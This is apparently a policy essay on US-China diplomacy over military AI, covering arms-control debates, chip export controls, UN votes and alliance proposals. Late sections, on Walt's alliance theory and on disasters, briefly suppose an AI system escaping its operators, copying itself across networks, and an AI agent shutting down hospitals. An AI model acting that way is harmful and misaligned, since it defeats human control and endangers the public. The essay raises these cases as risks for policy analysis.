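Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most uncompromising case against an AI treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that a treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, they say, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They compare the danger to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish. They recommend denying China the technology and moving as fast as possible.

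Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese complaints about chip controls in Geneva are evidence that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology and catch up. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that some believe Soviet concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first agreements. McGuire considers the 2024 promise on nuclear launch sensible but probably unique, because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

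The R Street Institute warns that harmless talks can drift into binding limits. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleships of five powers. By the time Japan left the treaty system in 1934, the others had spent years designing their navies around its limits. But Congress also held the United States back, because until 1934 it had not paid for as many ships as the limits allowed.

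These critics disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it plans to cheat, while McGuire thinks it distrusts arms control and will avoid real limits. Both views could be partly right if China likes broad international declarations, which constrain it little, but dislikes detailed agreements with Washington. China's proposal to ban only weapons that have all five "unacceptable" features fits that pattern.

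They also object more to agreements than to talks. McGuire would accept talks limited to safety if Washington also tightened its export controls. R Street wants talks without a signed agreement, and it approves of crisis channels. Even Dodge and Hochberg's argument about cheating is a weak objection to an alert line, because a government gains no weapon by failing to report an accident.

### The reply

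In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler concede China's poor record but still favor talks. They call military AI the easiest AI subject for the two countries to discuss, because both want to avoid an accidental war. Talks could help each side tell a malfunction from an attack, and American diplomats could use them to warn Beijing how Washington would respond to particular acts. They add that the United States could build on the principles for military AI it launched in 2023, which 54 other countries support.

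This need not contradict McGuire's view that nuclear launch is a special case, because he is asking where the two countries would give up AI, whereas Stokes and Remler want measures that leave weapons programmes largely alone. For example, a navy can agree on what its drone should do after a collision without limiting how many drones it builds.

Others challenge the claim that China does not take AI's dangers seriously. An author interviewed by The Wire China had heard from friends in the Biden administration that the Chinese had no memory of a Cuban missile crisis to make them want arms control. On an eight-day tour, he was surprised that people raised AI safety before he did, but he was visiting researchers and technology companies, not generals. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the two sides at the Geneva meeting had simply expected different conversations. Singer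 rejects any trade of chips for safety promises but still favours talks.

Former American officials who have negotiated with Beijing expect less from official talks than people who take part in unofficial ones. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former diplomat Jay Kimmel asked seven of these former officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate 12 possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample was only 13 people from one diplomat's contacts, but the gap suggests that experts who meet without governments may underestimate how easily an unrelated dispute can wreck official talks.

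### The cyber pledge of 2015

Critics of talks often cite the promise that Obama and Xi made in Washington on 25 September 2015. They said neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property by hacking to give companies a commercial advantage. The two governments also set up regular ministerial meetings on cybercrime and agreed to create a hotline, much as they did for AI in 2026.

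The pledge did not cover spying on governments and armed forces, which both countries do. That year Washington had discovered the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the American government's personnel office and blamed China, but the pledge did not prohibit such thefts. Volt Typhoon would not obviously break it either, because its purpose seems to be military. The word "intent" caused more trouble, because an investigator may find out which files a hacker took without learning whether the hacker meant them for an arms factory or a company that also sells to civilians.

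The best-known measurement came from FireEye, an American security company. In June 2016 it reported on 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it linked to China. Break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years, but FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. CrowdStrike, a competitor, had detected the first attempt on an American company the day after the two presidents spoke.

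The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, though he thought the agreement had reduced the hacking at first. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from dozens of technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese government denied the charge.

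Analysts disagree about why the numbers fell:

- **Pressure from Washington.** American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and the White House was preparing sanctions in the summer of 2015. FireEye's figures fell especially sharply that summer, before Xi's visit.
- **Changes inside China.** Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it harder for officers to hack for private profit. The decline began in mid-2014, so the pledge can't have started it.
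- **Better hiding.** The Ministry of State Security took over much of the work from the military, and its hackers were more skilled. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so theft may have fallen less than the figures suggest.

The dates point to American pressure and Chinese reforms more than to the pledge itself, but the figures aren't enough to separate the effects of those two causes. The pledge may still have helped by letting Xi meet an American demand without admitting that China had done anything wrong. Its effect then faded as the trade war began and China had less reason to hold back for the sake of good relations with Washington. Trump's first administration also replaced the ministers' talks with a new dialogue that covered cybersecurity, which met only once, in October 2017.

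Kimmel's description of the pledge as "short-lived and unenforceable" is fair, but theft fell for a year or two, which is more than the harshest critics would predict. Military AI is a more difficult case because cheating would usually be harder to detect than an intruder in a company's network.

### What would count as good faith?

An act is evidence of good faith only if a government acting in bad faith would be reluctant to do it. Agreeing to meet and making a warm statement after a summit are poor evidence, because a government that only wanted to gain time would do both.

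Washington would be most convinced if a Chinese officer with authority answered an emergency call during a dispute over Taiwan, when Beijing would normally use silence as a punishment. It would also help if China published a Chinese-language text of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, sent weapons engineers and officers to the AI Dialogue, or reported an accident with one of its systems before American intelligence found it. After the experience of 2015, Americans would also want any fall in hacking to continue once the threat of sanctions had passed.

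Writing from a Chinese perspective in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recommends that Washington avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, and that both governments let researchers meet without fear that it will affect their future travel. Xiao also suggests that agencies name contact points for AI emergencies, and criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own. The Trump administration went against the first recommendation in November 2026, when it announced new limits on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit.

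Military restraint would mean more to Beijing than good timing. The US Navy could give notice of drone surveys near China's coast and keep the drones away from Chinese exercises, though it would collect less intelligence. The Pentagon could also write a firmer rule on human control into Directive 3000.09 before asking China for one, which would answer the charge that Americans urge caution while moving fast themselves. Support from both parties in Congress would make such a rule harder for the next president to drop.

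Holding back arms sales to Taiwan is a less reliable signal. Trump has called the sales a bargaining chip, so Beijing may see a delay as an opening offer and ask for more.

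## Do chip export controls block cooperation or give leverage for it?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely to slow the development of Chinese military AI. Chinese leaders see the restrictions as an attempt to hold back the whole country. At Woodside in November 2023, Xi told Biden that suppressing China's technology was a way of containing its development. The United States is discussing the dangers of military AI with China while trying to deny China the hardware for it.

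### The October 2022 rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring exporters to get a government licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or machines that make advanced chips, and it set a policy of refusing most applications. The department was able to extend the rules to many chips made outside the United States because chip factories around the world depend on American software and machines. These include the chips that a Taiwanese company makes for Nvidia, the American company that leads the market.

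The stated purpose of the 2022 chip controls was mainly military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making". The bureau also listed uses in planning, logistics, nuclear weapons design, and autonomous systems for radar and jamming. Its other stated concern was the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

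The rules also cover civilian buyers because of "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing barriers between private companies and the defence industry. The bureau argued that this policy makes it harder to tell which goods will end up in military hands. A 2025 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supports this argument. It covered 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies or institutes outside the traditional state defence industry.

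Under the rules, a chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 does about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 5,000, just above the 2022 limit of 4,800. But that limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips very fast. Nvidia soon designed a version of the A100 with slower links for China, called the A800, and sold it legally.

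In October 2023 the bureau removed link speed from its criteria for restricting chips, which ended those sales. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Holland & Knight (2024), an American law firm, the December rule is meant to keep American technology out of Chinese chips with military uses.

### The H200 licences

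Trump loosened the controls in his second term. In December 2025, weeks after he met Xi in Busan, he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which score at least about 36,000, remained off limits.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials now review H200 applications case by case if the seller meets certain conditions. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and China may receive no more than half as many of a given chip as American customers do. The buyer must also screen remote users and may not use the chips for military purposes.

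That last condition is hard to enforce for the reason the bureau gave in 2022. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, says that the US had approved the sale of 272,000 AI chips to China by May. Some of the buyers the Commerce Department approved were on the Pentagon's list of companies that assist China's armed forces, though being on the list does not show that a company's H200s serve the army.

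Beijing then held up the purchases. In May 2026 Lizzi Lee wrote in DigiChina's forum that Chinese security officials would accept American chips only as a stopgap while China built its own industry, whereas Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips must stay outside mainland China.

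Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of US-licensed AI chips to China in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips.

### Rented chips and the bills in Congress

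Chinese companies can use American chips without owning them, for example by renting time on chips in Malaysia and training models over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Unusually, the bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

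Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

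Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media is also exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its parent company is based, not on whether the customer works for the Chinese military.

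Congress may go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The other measures under discussion since the summer are the Chip Security Act, which is meant to help the government track where exported chips go, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines.

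Neither chamber had held a final vote by 4 December. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### China's own controls

China's strongest countermeasure involves rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and American missiles and aircraft need them. The Pentagon has said one F-35 fighter contains more than 900 pounds of rare earth materials.

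In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals. That October it added five more and claimed authority over some foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. It also said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users. China suspended the October measures after Trump and Xi met in Busan, but kept the April ones.

The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, the same day as the tariff truce, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two governments have since extended the truce to January.

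China has also retaliated directly for chip rules. The day after the December 2024 American rule, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in military electronics and ammunition. It suspended that ban too after the Busan meeting.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology for AI agents that serve national defence and require licences for other technologies. The Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang* reported that a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), or ranked among the world's ten most capable.

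China's draft export controls would not cover technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

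The draft could complicate technical talks on safety. *Nanfengchuang* lists AI tools that help find software flaws among the restricted technologies. A Chinese engineer might therefore need a licence to explain to American counterparts how to test a model for hacking ability, unless the two governments agreed on an exemption.

### Have the controls slowed China's armed forces?

Chinese military purchase records provide the best direct evidence, and they suggest that the People's Liberation Army has been able to get the small numbers of chips it asks for. *Silicon Twist* (CSET, 2022) examined 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

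The buying continued after October 2022. In January 2024 Reuters reported on tenders in which Chinese military bodies, universities and state laboratories obtained small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. One military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s in October 2023 and one H100, a more powerful chip, three months later. In October 2025 Reuters found that researchers linked to the military were still citing the A100 in patent applications, though they may have bought the chips before the ban.

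These records leave out secret purchases and computing that contractors do for the military, and they do not show how many chips the armed forces wanted but could not get. Still, the controls were never likely to stop some kinds of military AI, such as programs that recognise ships, because a few chips are enough to train such a program and the chip that runs it aboard a drone can be too weak for the controls to cover.

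Smugglers bring far more chips into China than appear in the tenders. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. If CNAS's middle estimate is right and only 1% of the smuggled chips reached military users, those users would have received 1,400 chips.

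China can also make its own AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies it would make about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum.

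Both figures are small beside Nvidia's output. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's chips would provide 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, but Bessent also considers Chinese chips "probably many years behind". The shortage of Huawei chips therefore matters a great deal to a company training the largest models, but very little to an army that needs a few thousand chips and can take them before other buyers do.

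The controls probably affect the Chinese military mainly through civilian companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese military researchers have built planning tools on DeepSeek's models, so controls that weaken or delay those models would also weaken or delay the tools. AsiaOne's October report says the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. No public study shows how long the controls have delayed any Chinese weapon or command system.

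### Poison, leverage or neither

Some people think export controls undermine talks because Beijing cannot believe that a government trying to contain China also wants to make both countries safer. In the *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan blames the controls for stalling cooperation on military AI. In DigiChina's forum, the analyst Paul Triolo called the use of supply chains as weapons "a dead end" in which each control invites retaliation. He wanted the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos to lead to guardrails and crisis channels, not just more export controls. If this view is right, we should expect China to refuse or cut short AI talks when Washington tightens the controls, and to offer more when Washington loosens them.

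Others see the controls as leverage, since Washington could relax them in return for something it wants. In July 2025, after the government had decided to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip, Bessent called it "a negotiating chip" that the Americans had used in trade talks. If this view is right, China should accept limits on military AI if Washington offers enough chips in return.

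A third group would keep chip controls separate from safety talks. Biden's officials took this position in Geneva, and both McGuire and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment hold versions of it, although McGuire also wants tighter controls. By November 2026 Bessent had taken the same position, telling CNBC that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", as AsiaOne reported. If they are right, changes to the chip rules should not determine whether the talks succeed.

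### What happened when the rules changed

| Date | Chip policy | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2023 | The US tightens its rules on 17 October | Four weeks later, Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | The US refuses to discuss the rules | China protests in Geneva, and no second round follows |
| November to December 2024 | The US tightens its rules on 2 December | The Lima statement on nuclear weapons comes 16 days earlier |
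| January 2026 | The US allows H200 sales | No formal AI talks until September |
| September 2026 | The US keeps chips out of the talks | The two sides agree on the AI Dialogue and the incident channel |
| November 2026 | The US restricts rented chips on 16 November | Three days later, Trump and Xi reach the Shenzhen understanding |

The Geneva talks lapsed after China complained about chips, which best fits the view that export controls block cooperation. But the lapse fits almost as well with the view that the controls give leverage, because China may have been waiting for an offer that never came. It also shows that AI talks can be kept separate from chip controls only if both governments agree to do so.

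The September 2026 talks still excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, according to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, yet China agreed to the dialogue and the channel within days. This counts against the strongest version of the poison argument, in which China makes chips a condition of any cooperation.

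The Shenzhen meeting is stronger evidence against the view that export controls block cooperation. The Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips just before Trump met Xi there, and the meeting still produced an understanding on military decisions, at least according to Bessent. New controls were also followed by talks in the autumn of 2023, so Beijing can clearly tolerate them and keep talking.

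Distrust over chips may still make agreements less detailed, even if it does not prevent them. The Lima statement, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding were all short on detail. But China was secretive about its armed forces long before the United States restricted AI chips, and Washington also left these terms vague, so the lack of detail does not show whether distrust over chips was a cause.

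Whether the controls give leverage is harder to judge, because no American government is known to have offered China chips in exchange for limits on military AI. American officials did tie the release of the H20 chip to a deal that restored supplies of Chinese rare earths, which shows that chips can be used to win concessions. That kind of deal is easy to enforce, because Washington can see whether the rare-earth magnets arrive and stop issuing export licences if they don't. A limit on drone software would be much harder to check, and the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered.

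The H200 also shows that a concession is worth little if the other side doesn't want it, since Beijing itself restricted purchases of the chip. China may value other concessions more. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on the fast memory that Huawei's chips need. Offering to do so would give Washington more leverage than offering the H200, but relaxing those controls would also be more dangerous, because it would help China build an industry that no longer needed American permission.

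Congress could remove some of this leverage by banning the sale of Blackwell chips to China. Trump can change a Commerce Department rule when he likes, but he could not promise Xi chips that a statute banned unless the statute allowed him to make exceptions. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) judged that Trump might have to bargain with Congress. But a ban would also protect the safety talks from disputes over chips, because Chinese negotiators would gain less by pressing Bessent for sales he could not approve.

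The record so far best fits the view that the two countries handle chip controls and military AI talks separately. But six episodes are too few to establish this, and they are not independent, since they all involve the same Chinese leader and only two American administrations. In 2026 Xi also wanted a trade deal and good summits, which may explain his tolerance of the November rule better than any principle about chips. At about the same time, alarm over Mythos gave Beijing a new reason to talk.

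The governments also choose when to act. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Washington had frozen new technology controls to protect its trade talks. If officials hold back the controls most likely to end a dialogue, the ones they do impose will make controls look less harmful to dialogue than they are. Chinese negotiators may likewise have signed the 2026 agreements because they required so little of China. Nobody has yet seen how Beijing responds when Washington tightens the chip rules and asks for a significant military concession in the same month.

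## Could the major AI powers form an alliance?

An alliance would require far more of the United States and China than a dialogue and a phone line. Under some proposals, they would police the rest of the world together. So far, they have rarely supported the same multilateral text on military AI, even when it was non-binding.

### Their record in larger groups

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on what they called responsible AI in the military domain. The United States and China both endorsed a "Call to Action" at the first summit, in The Hague. The United States endorsed the text from Seoul in 2024 but China did not, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists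 45 states that endorsed that text, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* argues that Washington refused to sign the A Coruña declaration because it wants to stay free to deploy military AI quickly and because it would rather write standards with small groups of allies than with China. The first reason explains the refusal better, since China also stayed out and many of America's closest allies signed.

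The Seoul text called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that American officials wanted every country to accept that principle, but that Beijing avoided official statements on it. Two months after Seoul, Xi affirmed a version of it with Biden in Lima. China may find it easier to make a promise to Washington alone than to sign a text that American allies drafted.

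The United States also launched its own rules at the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that join promise, among other things, to train the people who use military AI and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included human control of nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped that point from the version published in November 2023. China has not joined. At The Hague, China's ambassador, Tan Jian, urged countries to work through the UN instead, according to Gizmodo's *China calls for more international cooperation*.

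China's votes at the UN have been more cautious than that advice suggests.

| UN resolution | United States | China | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | For | Abstained | 164 to 5 |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | For | Did not oppose or abstain | 165 to 2 |
| Military AI, 2025 | Against | Did not oppose or abstain | 167 to 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | 164 to 6 |
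| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained | 118 to 9 |

The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. American diplomats said the 2025 resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The totals for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

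In its resolution on nuclear command, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that run nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The United States, Britain and France had already pledged human control over nuclear use, but they voted against the resolution because they said it ignored AI's potential benefits for these systems, RSIS reported. Russia also opposed it, arguing that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. China abstained for reasons similar to those of the three Western states. With China's promise in Lima, four of the nine nuclear-armed states had pledged human control by then. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had made no comparable public pledge.

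Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. China and the United States have sometimes taken the same position there. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, both countries, along with Israel and Russia, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished a text that could serve as the basis of a treaty. After Russia, the United States and others demanded changes, the text no longer mentioned the design of weapons or whether their behaviour was predictable, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported.

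The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal through the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still had governments "negotiate" an instrument containing prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

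Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days before the conference ended. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Meanwhile, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate for binding rules on much the same subject. The two positions are consistent if Washington accepts the principle but does not want other countries to turn it into law. Løvold and Jurist blame the United States and Russia for the outcome and do not mention China. While Washington and Moscow objected, China did not have to reveal how strict a treaty it would accept.

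The United States and China fund some of the same research, though this does not commit either government to a rule. The UN's disarmament research institute set up a centre on AI and security in 2026 with money from all five major nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

### Five proposals

Writers use "alliance" and similar terms for plans that differ in who belongs, what members must do and what happens to non-members.

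In one kind of plan, Washington and Beijing would agree on rules and use their markets to spread them. Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, proposed this in *The One Danger That Should Unite the U.S. and China* (2025), drawing on ideas from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. The two governments would develop a mechanism, built into AI systems, that checks a system's planned actions against the law and basic moral norms. Other countries would adopt it because they want to trade with the two largest economies. Kissinger and Allison's plan relied on an international agency instead.

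Friedman's plan suits products that cross borders, such as cars and household robots. It would be much harder to apply to weapons, because neither army would let its rival help design the check that determines whether a missile carries out an order. Engineers also don't yet know how to build a check that a very capable AI system could not get around.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint research project, which would go further. Member states would develop the most advanced AI in a single, highly secure institution and ban that work everywhere else. They would share the benefits among themselves and allow work on narrower AI to continue. The proposal leaves open how to win political support for the ban and how to enforce it.

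Governments considered a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons in 1946. That June, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union was also secretly building its own bomb, and the plan failed. A joint AI project would raise the same dispute over who stops first, and this time both governments would have advanced national programmes to shut down.

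Supporters of a shared ban want nobody to build superintelligence for now, even jointly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. The coalition would also monitor smaller training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

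Such a treaty would need to deal with countries that refuse to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. If the United States and China did that together, they would be military allies in the ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The ban would also not affect most of today's military AI, which needs far less computing power.

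In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would be open to all countries, help poorer ones obtain and use AI, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. On that description, members would not have to defend one another or limit their weapons. Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The United States could hardly join an organisation based in Shanghai without abandoning that aim.

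Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would leave China out of the alliance. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he favours an "entente" in which democracies secure their supply of chips, slow their adversaries' access to them, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support, until even their rivals preferred to accept the same terms. Amodei's company would be among the coalition's suppliers, so his interest in the plan is commercial as well as political.

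Part of such an alliance already exists in Pax Silica, a partnership the United States launched in December 2025 with countries such as Japan and South Korea to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, joined the following month, so members seem to choose partners more for what they can supply than for how they are governed.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the entente a delusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so the democracies would be racing to build something that could destroy them too. Amodei's plan is sound only if the winner can control what it builds, and supporters of the shared ban believe it can't.

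### Can AI be the common enemy?

Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, offers the best-known account of why states become allies. For *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He concluded that states usually band together against whichever state threatens them most, which is not always the strongest one. In his theory, a state's threat depends on its total power, how near it is, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why most of Europe did not ally against the United States, the strongest country in the world, after 1945, because the Soviet Union was closer and looked more hostile.

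Walt's theory counts against Amodei's entente. If Chinese leaders saw a group of wealthy countries trying to gain military superiority through AI, they would have good reason to work more closely with Russia and other countries that felt threatened. They might also spend more on military AI, which the entente's members would especially want to avoid.

Walt's theory seems to favour a US-China alliance if both governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a greater danger than each other. An AI system that had escaped its operators might meet some of his conditions for a threat. It could attack computer networks and copy itself to machines in either country, so distance would offer no protection. Governments would react to what it did, even if people disagreed about whether it had intentions.

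However, Walt wrote about states. Germany and Japan were outside the alliance that fought them, whereas superintelligence would most likely come from a laboratory inside one of the allied countries, built by people whose government had funded their work or at least allowed it. To join forces against it, Washington would have to restrain American companies and Beijing would have to restrain Chinese ones, and each would have to stop hoping that its own laboratories would give it an advantage.

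If a Chinese laboratory came close to superintelligence, American officials would have reason to fear that the system might escape and endanger both countries, which would favor an alliance. But China might instead control the system and use it against the United States, and fear of that would lead them to arm against China. Walt's theory predicts an alliance only if leaders in both countries fear escape more than the other country's control of the system. Trump has mostly dismissed the fear of escape, and the *Qiushi* essay that took it seriously did not recommend an alliance.

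A disaster could persuade the United States and China to form an alliance. Ronald Reagan told Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 that their countries would quickly forget their differences if aliens invaded. States have often become allies only after an enemy attacked, as the United States did in December 1941. Waiting for an AI to attack is risky, because by then it might be too powerful for anyone to defeat. But a smaller disaster, such as an AI agent shutting down hospitals in both countries, could frighten the two governments into cooperating while they still had time.

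### The precedents

During Xi's visit in September 2026, he and Trump recalled that their countries had been allies in the Second World War, Xinhua reported. That alliance is a useful precedent, but it gives little hope of lasting friendship. America's ally was Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which the Communists overthrew in 1949. Five years after Japan surrendered, American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other in Korea.

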